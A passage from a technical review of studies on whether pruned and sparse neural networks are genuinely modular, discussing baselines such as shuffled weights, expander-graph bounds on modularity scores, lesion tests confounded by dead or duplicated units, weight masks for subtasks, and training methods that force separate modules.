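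A reply posted under the newsletter refers to "our pruned networks", so it presumably comes from one of the paper's authors. It argues that a graph can lose most of its edges without becoming clusterable, since expander graphs are very sparse but hard to cluster. It also reports that the pruned networks were more clusterable than copies with randomly permuted weights.

In an expander graph, every set with at most half of the volume sends at least a fixed share of its edges outside, however large the graph is. The best expanders are Ramanujan graphs. If every vertex has r edges, the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, apart from r itself and −r in bipartite graphs, lie between −2√(r − 1) and 2√(r − 1). For a Ramanujan graph that isn't bipartite, McDiarmid and Skerman's eigenvalue bound then gives:

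Q ≤ 2√(r − 1)/r

With 44 edges per vertex, as in the pruned MLP, Q is at most 0.30. For large graphs in which every vertex has 44 edges, the theorem of Agdur and colleagues guarantees a Q of at least about 0.04. The expander argument refutes the claim that pruning makes a network clusterable by definition, but not the weaker objection that pruning raises the lowest score a network can have.

The reply concedes that expander graphs don't have a topology compatible with a neural network. That concession is too broad, because a single layer can be an expander. It very probably is one if every unit has at least three edges and they connect at random to the next layer. A stack of such layers can still be split by depth while cutting relatively few edges, but that split also exists before pruning.

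Successful pruning doesn't require a mask that is more clusterable than chance, and trained networks are more direct evidence of this than expander graphs. The pruned MNIST networks without dropout kept their accuracy, although nine of their ten masks were less clusterable than random ones. The small convolutional networks also kept their accuracy, and they were no more clusterable than their layer shuffles.

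The second argument in the reply wrongly treats a network with permuted weights as a randomly pruned network, since random pruning leaves the surviving weights where training put them. The result also does not hold for every architecture, and the convolutional networks are a counterexample. It still addresses Zach's objection for the MLPs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, because each network has the same sparsity as its permuted copies.

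Shah asked whether bigger models score as more modular only because they offer more chances to find good cuts, and what default we should compare them with. The example was ResNet-50, which had one of the lowest n-cuts in the paper. Filan and colleagues compared it and five other large networks, none of them pruned, with 100 shuffles each:

| Network | Network's n-cut | Shuffles' n-cut |
|---|---|---|
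| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 |

ResNet-50 lies 6.875 below the structureless value of 11, and its shuffles lie 6.815 below it. About 99 percent of its apparent modularity therefore comes from its architecture and the weight sizes in each layer. The remaining 0.06 is unlikely to be chance, since the shuffles had a standard deviation of only 0.001, but it is small. A network can differ from its shuffles by many standard deviations without being highly modular.

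### How recent papers handle density

Spatially embedded recurrent networks are a natural case for matched training. Achterberg and colleagues (2023) gave the units fixed positions and penalized long connections more than short ones. The resulting networks were sparse and modular and still performed well. Attributing the modularity to space requires comparing them with a network trained without positions that is equally sparse and performs equally well.

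Mészáros and colleagues used a similar distance penalty in networks whose units can move, and trained networks with a plain L1 penalty for comparison. As the penalty grew, Q rose steadily in the networks with the distance penalty, but in the L1 networks it peaked before the strongest penalty. Stronger penalties also made the networks sparser and less accurate, and the reported Q isn't normalized for this. Networks compared at the same penalty strength may therefore differ in sparsity and accuracy.

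At the strongest penalty, Mészáros and colleagues could remove every recurrent connection from the networks without a distance cost, and accuracy didn't fall. The Q of those recurrent weights therefore describes connections that the networks don't use for their task.

Their second measure, the clustering coefficient, does have a control for density. It measures how often two units connected to a third are also connected to each other. In a random graph this happens with a probability equal to the graph's density, so the raw coefficient depends heavily on sparsity. Mészáros and colleagues divided the coefficient by its value in a random graph with the same density or, for weighted graphs, by its value in randomly permuted weight matrices. Neither comparison preserves degrees, and hubs alone can create many triangles of connected units.

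The two measures also rank the networks differently. Under a strong penalty, the distance cost gave the highest Q but lower normalized clustering than plain L1. The missing control may explain part of this difference, but triangles and modules are different structures, so the rankings could differ even if both measures had the same controls.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 32,768 units and analyzes the connections among 8,192 of them. The matrix of these connections has about 67 million entries but far fewer free parameters, because it is the product of two narrow matrices. Most entries are small and resemble noise. Keeping only those of at least 1.2 leaves 46,820 directed edges, or 0.07 percent of the entries, and a mean degree of about 11.

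At that mean degree, Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives a random graph a Q of about 0.29, so a positive Q would mean little without a comparison. Kosowski and colleagues compared the trained graph with random graphs and with products of random narrow matrices. The matrix products are a good baseline because they account for any modularity that comes from the narrow matrices themselves. As the threshold was lowered and more entries were kept, the Q of both baselines quickly fell toward zero, but the trained graph's Q stayed almost constant to well above a million entries, where the formula gives a random graph only about 0.06.

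Sparsity can't explain this pattern. Lowering the threshold from 1.2 to about 1.0 raised the trained graph's Q, although adding edges at random would normally lower it. Uneven degrees may still contribute, because neither baseline reproduces them. A few units in the trained graph have far more edges than the rest, and a drawing of the graph shows a dense core with a sparse periphery. Kosowski and colleagues consider this consistent with modularity, but uneven degrees can produce a core and periphery without any modules. Rewiring the thresholded graph while preserving each unit's degree would be a simple test. Another limitation is that the detailed results come from one representative matrix in one of five trained models.

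Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, compared eleven kinds of recurrent network, most of them with starting weights or unit positions based on recordings from mouse visual cortex. Three kinds reached a Q of 0.4 to 0.5, while weakly constrained ones stayed near 0.1. The networks also differed greatly in how evenly their weight was distributed, with entropies from about 0.02 to 6, so the differences in Q can't be attributed to the cortical data alone.

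Shakiba and colleagues found that modularity, concentrated weights and good performance don't always occur together. One kind of network had highly concentrated weights and accuracies of 98.5, 88.0 and 95.1 percent on the three tasks, without comparably strong modularity. Another was among the most modular but had nearly uniform weights and performed poorly on two tasks. They also drew new values for the nonzero starting weights while keeping their positions, a test much like a nonzero shuffle. Performance fell clearly, so the mask and the distribution of weights were not enough to explain the benefit. They used this test to study performance, and it doesn't provide a baseline for Q.

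Qian and colleagues trained networks to compute four independent functions, each with its own input and output. They added noise to the units during training and looked for a large gap between the fourth and fifth eigenvalues of the Laplacian, which indicates four clusters. The gap appeared when the noise grew with a unit's activity. Constant noise, which has the same effect as an L2 penalty, did not produce it. This comparison between training methods is not fully matched. In small networks, stronger noise widened the gap but also increased the error on test data.

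Knowing the right number of clusters is a useful check, because sparsity has no general tendency to produce exactly four. The first hidden layer is an exception because it receives only four inputs. If each unit keeps a weight from just one of them, the units form four separate clusters whatever the task. Deeper layers don't have this problem, since each receives signals from 32 units. To rule out this effect in the first layer, one could train the same architecture on functions that mix all four inputs and compare the two networks at equal sparsity.

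## Testing whether the clusters have separate functions

No score computed from the weight graph can establish that the clusters have functions, because a network can be more clusterable than every comparison network and still compute nothing. Replacing all the hidden biases of a pruned MLP with a very large negative number makes every hidden unit output zero on every image, so the network's output is always the same. If the MLP was more clusterable than every comparison network before this change, it still is, because the graph leaves out biases and so the n-cut, Q and the gap to any set of shuffles stay the same. Reversing the signs of randomly chosen weights would also ruin the network without changing the graph.

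An activation graph depends on the data, but a unit can correlate strongly with others and still have no effect on the output.

The clusters that an algorithm returns may also be the wrong ones to test. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied the Louvain algorithm, a common method of searching for a division with a high Q, to layered networks with modules that visibly run from input to output. The algorithm cut many of these modules into shorter pieces. It also returned densely connected areas next to the input that spanned only one layer of weights. One reason is that the usual Q does not account for the layers.

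### Removing clusters

A lesion test removes a group of units and measures how much worse the network performs. Hod and colleagues divided several image classifiers into 16 or 32 clusters, then treated the part of each cluster in each layer as a separate cluster. They set all weights into and out of a cluster's units to zero and recorded the drop in test accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer. They trained all the networks without pruning, so the results don't show how pruning affects the clusters.

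The drop in accuracy when a cluster is removed measures the cluster's importance. Hod and colleagues also measured coherence, which is how consistently a cluster's units deal with the same thing. One measure of coherence is the difference between the largest and smallest accuracy drop across classes. If a cluster specialized in recognizing sevens, removing it would reduce accuracy on sevens far more than on other digits.

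To combine the results, they ranked each cluster among its 19 random sets and turned the rank into a percentile p. It ranges from 0.025, for a cluster that did more damage than all 19 sets, to 0.975. With n clusters:

Fisher statistic = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

The statistic averages 0.98 for random ranks and has a maximum of 3.69. Because the logarithm is steep near zero, a few very important clusters can raise it even if many others are unimportant. A second number, the effect measure, describes the typical cluster. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing the cluster and μ is the average damage from removing its random sets. A value of 1 means no difference between the two, and a cluster whose removal does no damage counts as 0.

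| Network | Clusters based on | Importance: Fisher, effect | Coherence by class: Fisher, effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Weights | 2.13, 1.123 | 0.91, 0.701 |
| MLP, MNIST | Activations | 1.46, 0.883 | 1.00, 0.646 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Weights | 1.29, 0.837 | 0.84, 0.527 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50, 0.682 | 2.12, 0.407 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activations | 1.40, 0.926 | 0.97, 0.679 |
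| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54, 1.205 | 0.49, 0.790 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42, 0.926 | 1.13, 0.957 |

In the MNIST networks, the Fisher statistic of 2.13 would result if 42 percent of the clusters did more damage than all their random sets and the rest ranked at random. In the CIFAR-10 VGG, some clusters were also unusually important, but the typical cluster was not. The effect measure of 0.682 corresponds to a cluster that does about half as much damage as a random set.

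The clusters mostly lacked coherence by class. The effect measure was below 1 in every network, so removing a cluster usually affected the classes more evenly than removing random units did. The weight-based clusters of the CIFAR-10 VGG had a high Fisher statistic of 2.12, but their effect measure was the lowest in the table, so at most a few of them specialized in particular classes.

Clusters did better on another test of coherence, in which Hod and colleagues searched for the image that most strongly excites a cluster's units. They reasoned that a single image can excite all the units only if they respond to related features. Clusters usually scored higher than random sets of units, with a Fisher statistic of 1.32 for weight-based clusters in the MNIST MLPs and 2.34 for activation-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 VGG. The units in many clusters therefore seem to share input features without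 being devoted to a single class.

Hod and colleagues also looked at networks that add two half-width digits, the task on which Filan and colleagues had found a larger excess in modularity over shuffled networks. In pictures of what the first-layer clusters respond to, almost every cluster favored one half of the image, and random sets of units did so less. This is fairly direct evidence of a division of labor, but it covers only the first hidden layer, and Hod and colleagues present it as an illustration without statistics.

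### What dead units do to a lesion test

A cluster of dead ReLU units can look like a well-separated module in the weight graph if a penalty has weakened its links to the rest of the network. Removing the cluster does not reduce accuracy, so it correctly fails the lesion test.

Dead units in the random comparison sets make clusters of live units look more important than they are. Suppose 50 of a layer's 100 units are dead, and the clustering produces five clusters of ten live units and five of ten dead ones. Suppose also that accuracy falls in proportion to the number of live units removed, so every live unit matters equally. A random set of ten contains about five live units. Removing a live cluster therefore lowers accuracy twice as much as removing a random set does on average, and nearly always more than removing any of the 19 random sets. Removing a dead cluster has no effect.

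This layer has an effect measure of about 0.67 and a Fisher statistic of about 1.86, compared with 0.682 and 1.50 for Hod and colleagues' VGG. Sorting live units from dead ones is therefore enough to produce this kind of result without any specialization. This explanation is plausible for their VGG networks because they trained them with an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights of dead channels, but they don't report how many channels were dead. A few vital clusters among many dispensable ones would also produce this kind of result.

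The remedy is to remove useless units first, or at least draw the random sets only from live units. Matching the random sets on degree as well would show whether a cluster matters only because its units have large weights.

The search for the most exciting image doesn't reveal dead units because it adds up the absolute values of the units' sums before the ReLU. An image that pushes a dead unit's sum far below zero therefore counts as much as one that pushes a live unit's sum equally far above zero.

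### Near-copies and the effect of dropout

Clusters of redundant units pass the lesion test more easily than they should. If ten units in a layer are near-copies, removing all ten eliminates whatever they compute, while removing a random set of ten leaves most of the copies in place. The cluster therefore looks important even if its function is simple enough for one unit to compute.

Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think redundancy doesn't explain all their results. First, activation-based clustering should find near-copies more easily than weight-based clustering, yet its clusters weren't reliably more important or coherent. Second, VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer copies, often had higher scores. The second reason is hard to check because the published lesion and image-based results for these networks are identical in all 16 numbers,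 so at least one set must be a copying error.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, studied the effect of dropout and weight penalties on a larger set of networks. They trained 270 small MLPs on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 percent accuracy. They connected every pair of units in a layer by an edge whose strength was the similarity between the two units, rather than using the network's weights as edges, and then searched for the division with the highest Q.

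They used four measures of similarity, each in a raw and a normalized version, for eight in all. Two of the four are upstream measures, which depend on how the input drives the units:

- how strongly the activities of the two units vary together across images
- how similarly the two units react to small changes in the pixels

The other two are downstream measures, which depend on what the units do to the output:

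- how similarly the network's outputs react to small changes in the two units
- how much the effect of one unit on the error depends on the activity of the other

Lange and colleagues found that L1 had a weak effect on Q, similar to that of L2, and that L1 and L2 left the weights about equally sparse. They had expected L1 to raise Q and dropout to lower it. In a similarity graph, L1 can't raise Q simply by deleting edges.

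Dropout raised Q more than either penalty, especially with the upstream measures. The number of clusters barely changed, so the increase came from a sharper contrast between them. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the units in a cluster behave almost like copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can replace a unit that is turned off during training. They add that this has little to do with what people usually mean by a module.

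In an extreme case, where a layer's 64 units consist of four unrelated groups of 16 perfect copies, Q is 0.75. Four units without copies could do the same work, and their graph would have no edges.

Near-copies usually have similar weights too, so they share neighbors in a weight graph and tend to land in the same cluster. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. If so, pruned dropout networks are much more clusterable than their shuffles partly because of duplication, which sparsity-matched comparisons can't detect. We could test for duplication by removing all but one of a cluster's units and giving the remaining unit the cluster's combined outgoing weights. The cluster was mostly copies if accuracy recovers.

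Clusters based on upstream similarity also had little in common with those based on downstream similarity, even within the same layer. Measures of the same type agreed fairly well. The disagreement was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Two units can therefore detect similar features but have different effects downstream. This may be why Hod and colleagues found clusters that shared input features but had no connection to particular classes.

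### Two subnetworks with a known boundary

The studies described so far looked for clusters in ordinary networks. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, instead built networks with two modules and varied how strongly the modules were connected. Each module had 100 recurrent units, all connected to one another, and received one of two handwritten digits. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module can recognize its own digit alone and needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd.

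With p for the fraction of possible links between the modules that exist, the Q of the division into the two modules is:

Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Béna and Goodman used three measures of specialization. Each compares how strongly a module is tied to its own digit with how strongly it is tied to the other one:

specialization = (own − other)/(own + other)

Three measures test how closely each module is tied to its own digit. The first retrains a module's final output layer to name a digit and records the accuracy. The module's signals must pass through just five units, because a full output layer could learn to name the digit even from a module with random weights. The second finds the 5 percent of the network's weights that are most useful for naming a digit and counts how many lie in each module. The third measures how little a module's activity changes when one digit stays fixed and the other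 changes. A module tied only to its own digit scores 1, and one tied equally to both digits scores 0.

| Links in each direction | p | Q | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | Little or none |
| 1,765 | 0.176 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| About 1,100 | 0.11 | 0.40 | Begins to rise substantially by the weight measure |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | Begins to rise by the other two measures |
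| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | Highest by all three |

The modules had almost no specialization even at a Q of 0.35, which would normally count as a sign of real communities. Missing edges can't have inflated this Q by chance, because the designers chose the boundary between the modules. The thresholds in the table show that a correct and fairly strong structural division can exist without a functional one. They don't carry over directly to other networks, since Q can't exceed 0.5 with two equal modules but can with more.

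Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with 25 units per module. They replaced the weight measure with a lesion test and again found only weak specialization at Q values above 0.4. When they varied other conditions, specialization was stronger in small modules with few links and separate inputs. It disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because each digit then gives a lot of information about the other. Scarce units and connections can thus push a network toward specialization, so sparsity may sometimes cause real modularity instead of just inflating the measurement.

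They also found two ways a functional test can mislead. When each module had its own output, one module often became the main source of the network's decisions and learned to identify both digits. Specialization was then low on all three measures, although one module produced the decision using signals from the other, which is arguably a division of labor. Specialization also changed over time. With many links, it dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange signals, so a test at an earlier step would have given a different result.

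### Finding the weights for a known subtask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that clustering units may not be enough to reveal functions, because two functions can share units while using different weights. They instead look for the weights a network uses for a chosen subtask. After training the network, they freeze its weights and give each one an adjustable probability of being kept. They then train these probabilities on the subtask alone, with a penalty for every weight kept. The resulting mask leaves some weights at their original values and sets the others to zero.

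This method needs less cleaning than a lesion test. Weights attached to dead units don't help with the subtask, so the penalty for keeping weights should remove them from the mask.

Csordás and colleagues test for two properties: different functions should use different weights, and a function that the network needs twice should use the same weights both times. To test the first property, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between, so the networks had specialized to some extent. With only the addition weights left, the MLP tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

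For the second test, the network had to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. An MLP with only the weights for the first sum got that sum right 100 percent of the time and the second 1 percent of the time, which is chance. With those weights removed and all others restored, it got the first sum right 20 percent of the time and the second 94 percent. A recurrent network separated the sums more cleanly, getting the first right 2 percent of the time and the second 100 percent after the same removal.

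The networks had therefore learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights. A lesion test would show that each set is important and dedicated to its own output, even though both do the same calculation. Weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. When a task has separate inputs or outputs, clear modules may reflect only that layout.

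A weakness of masks is that training them is a powerful search, which can find working subnetworks even in networks with random weights. Béna and Goodman point this out, and they therefore checked that their masks worked substantially better in trained networks, a control that any mask experiment needs.

Shi and colleagues use a related test to argue that L1 creates real functional modules. They trained MLPs to do five calculations on the same two numbers, including a + b, ab and a(a + b), each with its own set of outputs. For each calculation, they selected the quarter of the weights that affected its outputs most and silenced the rest.

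Without a penalty, the selected weights only partly preserved their calculation. With a moderate L1 penalty, a similar number of weights preserved it much better. With a stronger L1 penalty, far fewer weights kept almost the full accuracy, and performance on the other calculations fell. With an L2 penalty of the same strength, the selected sets of weights were larger and less accurate.

Shi and colleagues also scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on a single calculation. In the last block of hidden weights, the median score was 0.277 without an L1 penalty, 0.481 with a moderate one and 0.883 with a strong one. The first block remained fairly unspecialized. The researchers could also connect the selected sets along a different pathway to reproduce a composite calculation without retraining.

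Missing edges alone can't produce these results, because the test measures what the remaining weights can do. But the separate outputs favor specialization in the last layers. Also, nobody clustered these networks, so we don't know whether the weights for each calculation would form clusters in a graph.

### Pruning to recover a known task structure

If sparsity can bring out real modules, pruning may help find them. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested this in *Neural Sculpting* on logical functions they built from known parts, so that they could check the recovered modules against those parts.

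They first showed that ordinary training can hide a task's structure. In one function, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and two other outputs only on the last two. For each pair of input and output, they multiplied the absolute weights along every connecting path and added up the products. The irrelevant paths were significantly weaker than the relevant ones in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three, even though these deeper networks computed the function perfectly. Positive and negative paths can cancel, so the sum can be large even when the output doesn't depend on the input.

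They prune in two stages. First, they remove the hidden units that would change the error least if silenced. They estimate this change by multiplying each unit's activity by the gradient of the error with respect to that activity. They retrain the network after each round, and when it can no longer match the original accuracy, they go back one round and remove fewer units at a time. Then they prune individual weights in the same way, starting with the smallest.

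It helps to prune units before weights. Pruning only weights separated the independent inputs but failed to recover a densely connected part shared by several outputs, probably because the first rounds removed some weights from every unit. Pruning units first also removes many useless ones. A dead ReLU unit has zero activity and a unit without outgoing weights has zero gradient, so both get a score of zero and are among the first removed.

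To find modules, Patil and colleagues group the units of each layer by which later units they can reach. They then merge groups in adjacent layers if nearly all the connections of each lead to the other. They ran 36 trials per task, with three widths, three depths and four random starts. The slides that Patil and colleagues made for the paper give the counts for the logical functions:

| Task | Trials with the correct modules |
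|---|---|
| Two parts with separate inputs | 36 of 36 |
| One part that several outputs reuse | 35 of 36 |
| Parts with separate inputs and reuse | 36 of 36 |
| No separate parts | 36 of 36 |
| Classifying two MNIST digits side by side | 33 of 36 |

The function without separate parts is the most informative test of whether sparsity creates false modules. Even when networks computing this function had been pruned as far as possible without losing accuracy, the method found a single module every time. Pruning therefore didn't create false modules, at least on this small function. The method also has some protection against them, because in doubtful cases it compares the number of later units that two units can both reach with the number expected from how many each can reach.

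On harder tasks, the method often failed to find parts that had overlapping inputs or that few outputs used. Networks with too few layers merged the later stages of a hierarchy into one module. In a task with two digit images and three logical outputs, the method usually found the output modules, but it recovered the two input modules reliably only in deeper networks. It rarely divided the middle layers correctly at any depth, although all the networks reached 98 percent accuracy. If the task's structure is unknown, a single module could mean either that the task has no separate parts or that the network was too shallow to separate them.

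### Training networks to have separate modules

Forcing clusters to separate tests the link between structure and function more directly. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divided layers into four arbitrary blocks and added a reward during training for keeping weights inside the blocks. They measured clusterability as the share of the squared weights inside blocks, which is 1/4 for random weights and 1 when there are no links between blocks.

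They then ran the networks with only one block active, to test whether that block was sufficient for a task, and with only that block switched off, to test whether it was necessary. In a network for CIFAR-10, one block was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. Ordinary networks that the researchers had cut into four arbitrary blocks showed similar preferences for certain classes, so this result is not clear evidence of specialization. In the language model Gemma, which they trained on chemistry questions, hardly any block specialized in a type of question, with or without the reward.

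The results for GPT-2, another language model, seem more favorable, but weak blocks with no specialties would also produce them. In the version with separated blocks, at most one or two blocks could each handle a typical sample alone, while in the ordinary version three or four often could. However, for about 80 percent of the samples, no separated block gave the right answer alone. If four blocks succeed independently and all fail on 80 percent of samples, exactly one succeeds on about 92 percent of the rest, even if none of them is specialized.

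The separated networks were easier to take apart, but that doesn't show their modules were more specialized. Golechha and colleagues searched for the smallest part of each CIFAR-10 network that could still recognize a given class, and this part was on average 61 percent larger in ordinary networks than in separated ones. The links between blocks made up less than 0.4 percent of the parameters, so removing them can't account for the difference.

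Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, compared this method with one that leaves the weights unconstrained. They divided a layer into four modules and let only the most active module pass on its signals for each image. They added one term to the training error to favor a clear winner for every image and another to keep all four modules in use. Neither term used the class labels.

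They measured specialization by the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. This is zero if the class doesn't help predict which module is most active, and can reach 1.39 with four equally used modules. They also assigned each class to the module that was most active for the largest number of its images, then removed the modules one at a time. The last two columns of the table show, for two layers, how many more percentage points of accuracy a module's own classes lost than the other classes did when that module was removed.

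| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 | Mutual information | Extra loss, second layer | Extra loss, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Reward for clusterability | 57.7% | 0.049 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Competition between modules | 57.8% | 0.649 | 11.0 | 18.2 |

Measured by mutual information, the reward for clusterability produced almost no semantic specialization, while competition produced a lot. Classes of the same broad type, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. The lesion results are much less clear. In the second layer, the network trained for clusterability had the largest extra loss, and competition did barely better than ordinary training. Rossigneux and Haroun emphasize that competition spread the classes evenly over the four modules, whereas with the reward for clusterability most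 classes belonged to one or two of them.

The extra loss of 10.6 points in the ordinary network means zero is the wrong baseline for this test. Each class is assigned to the block that responds to it most, so removing that block tends to hurt performance on that class even if the division into blocks is arbitrary.

Competition also produced modules that could work alone, but only if they worked alone during training. In a control experiment, all modules stayed active during training. Which module was most active still depended strongly on the class, but accuracy fell when only that module could pass on its signals. Because the method doesn't penalize links between modules, a network specialized in this way may not look modular in its weight graph.
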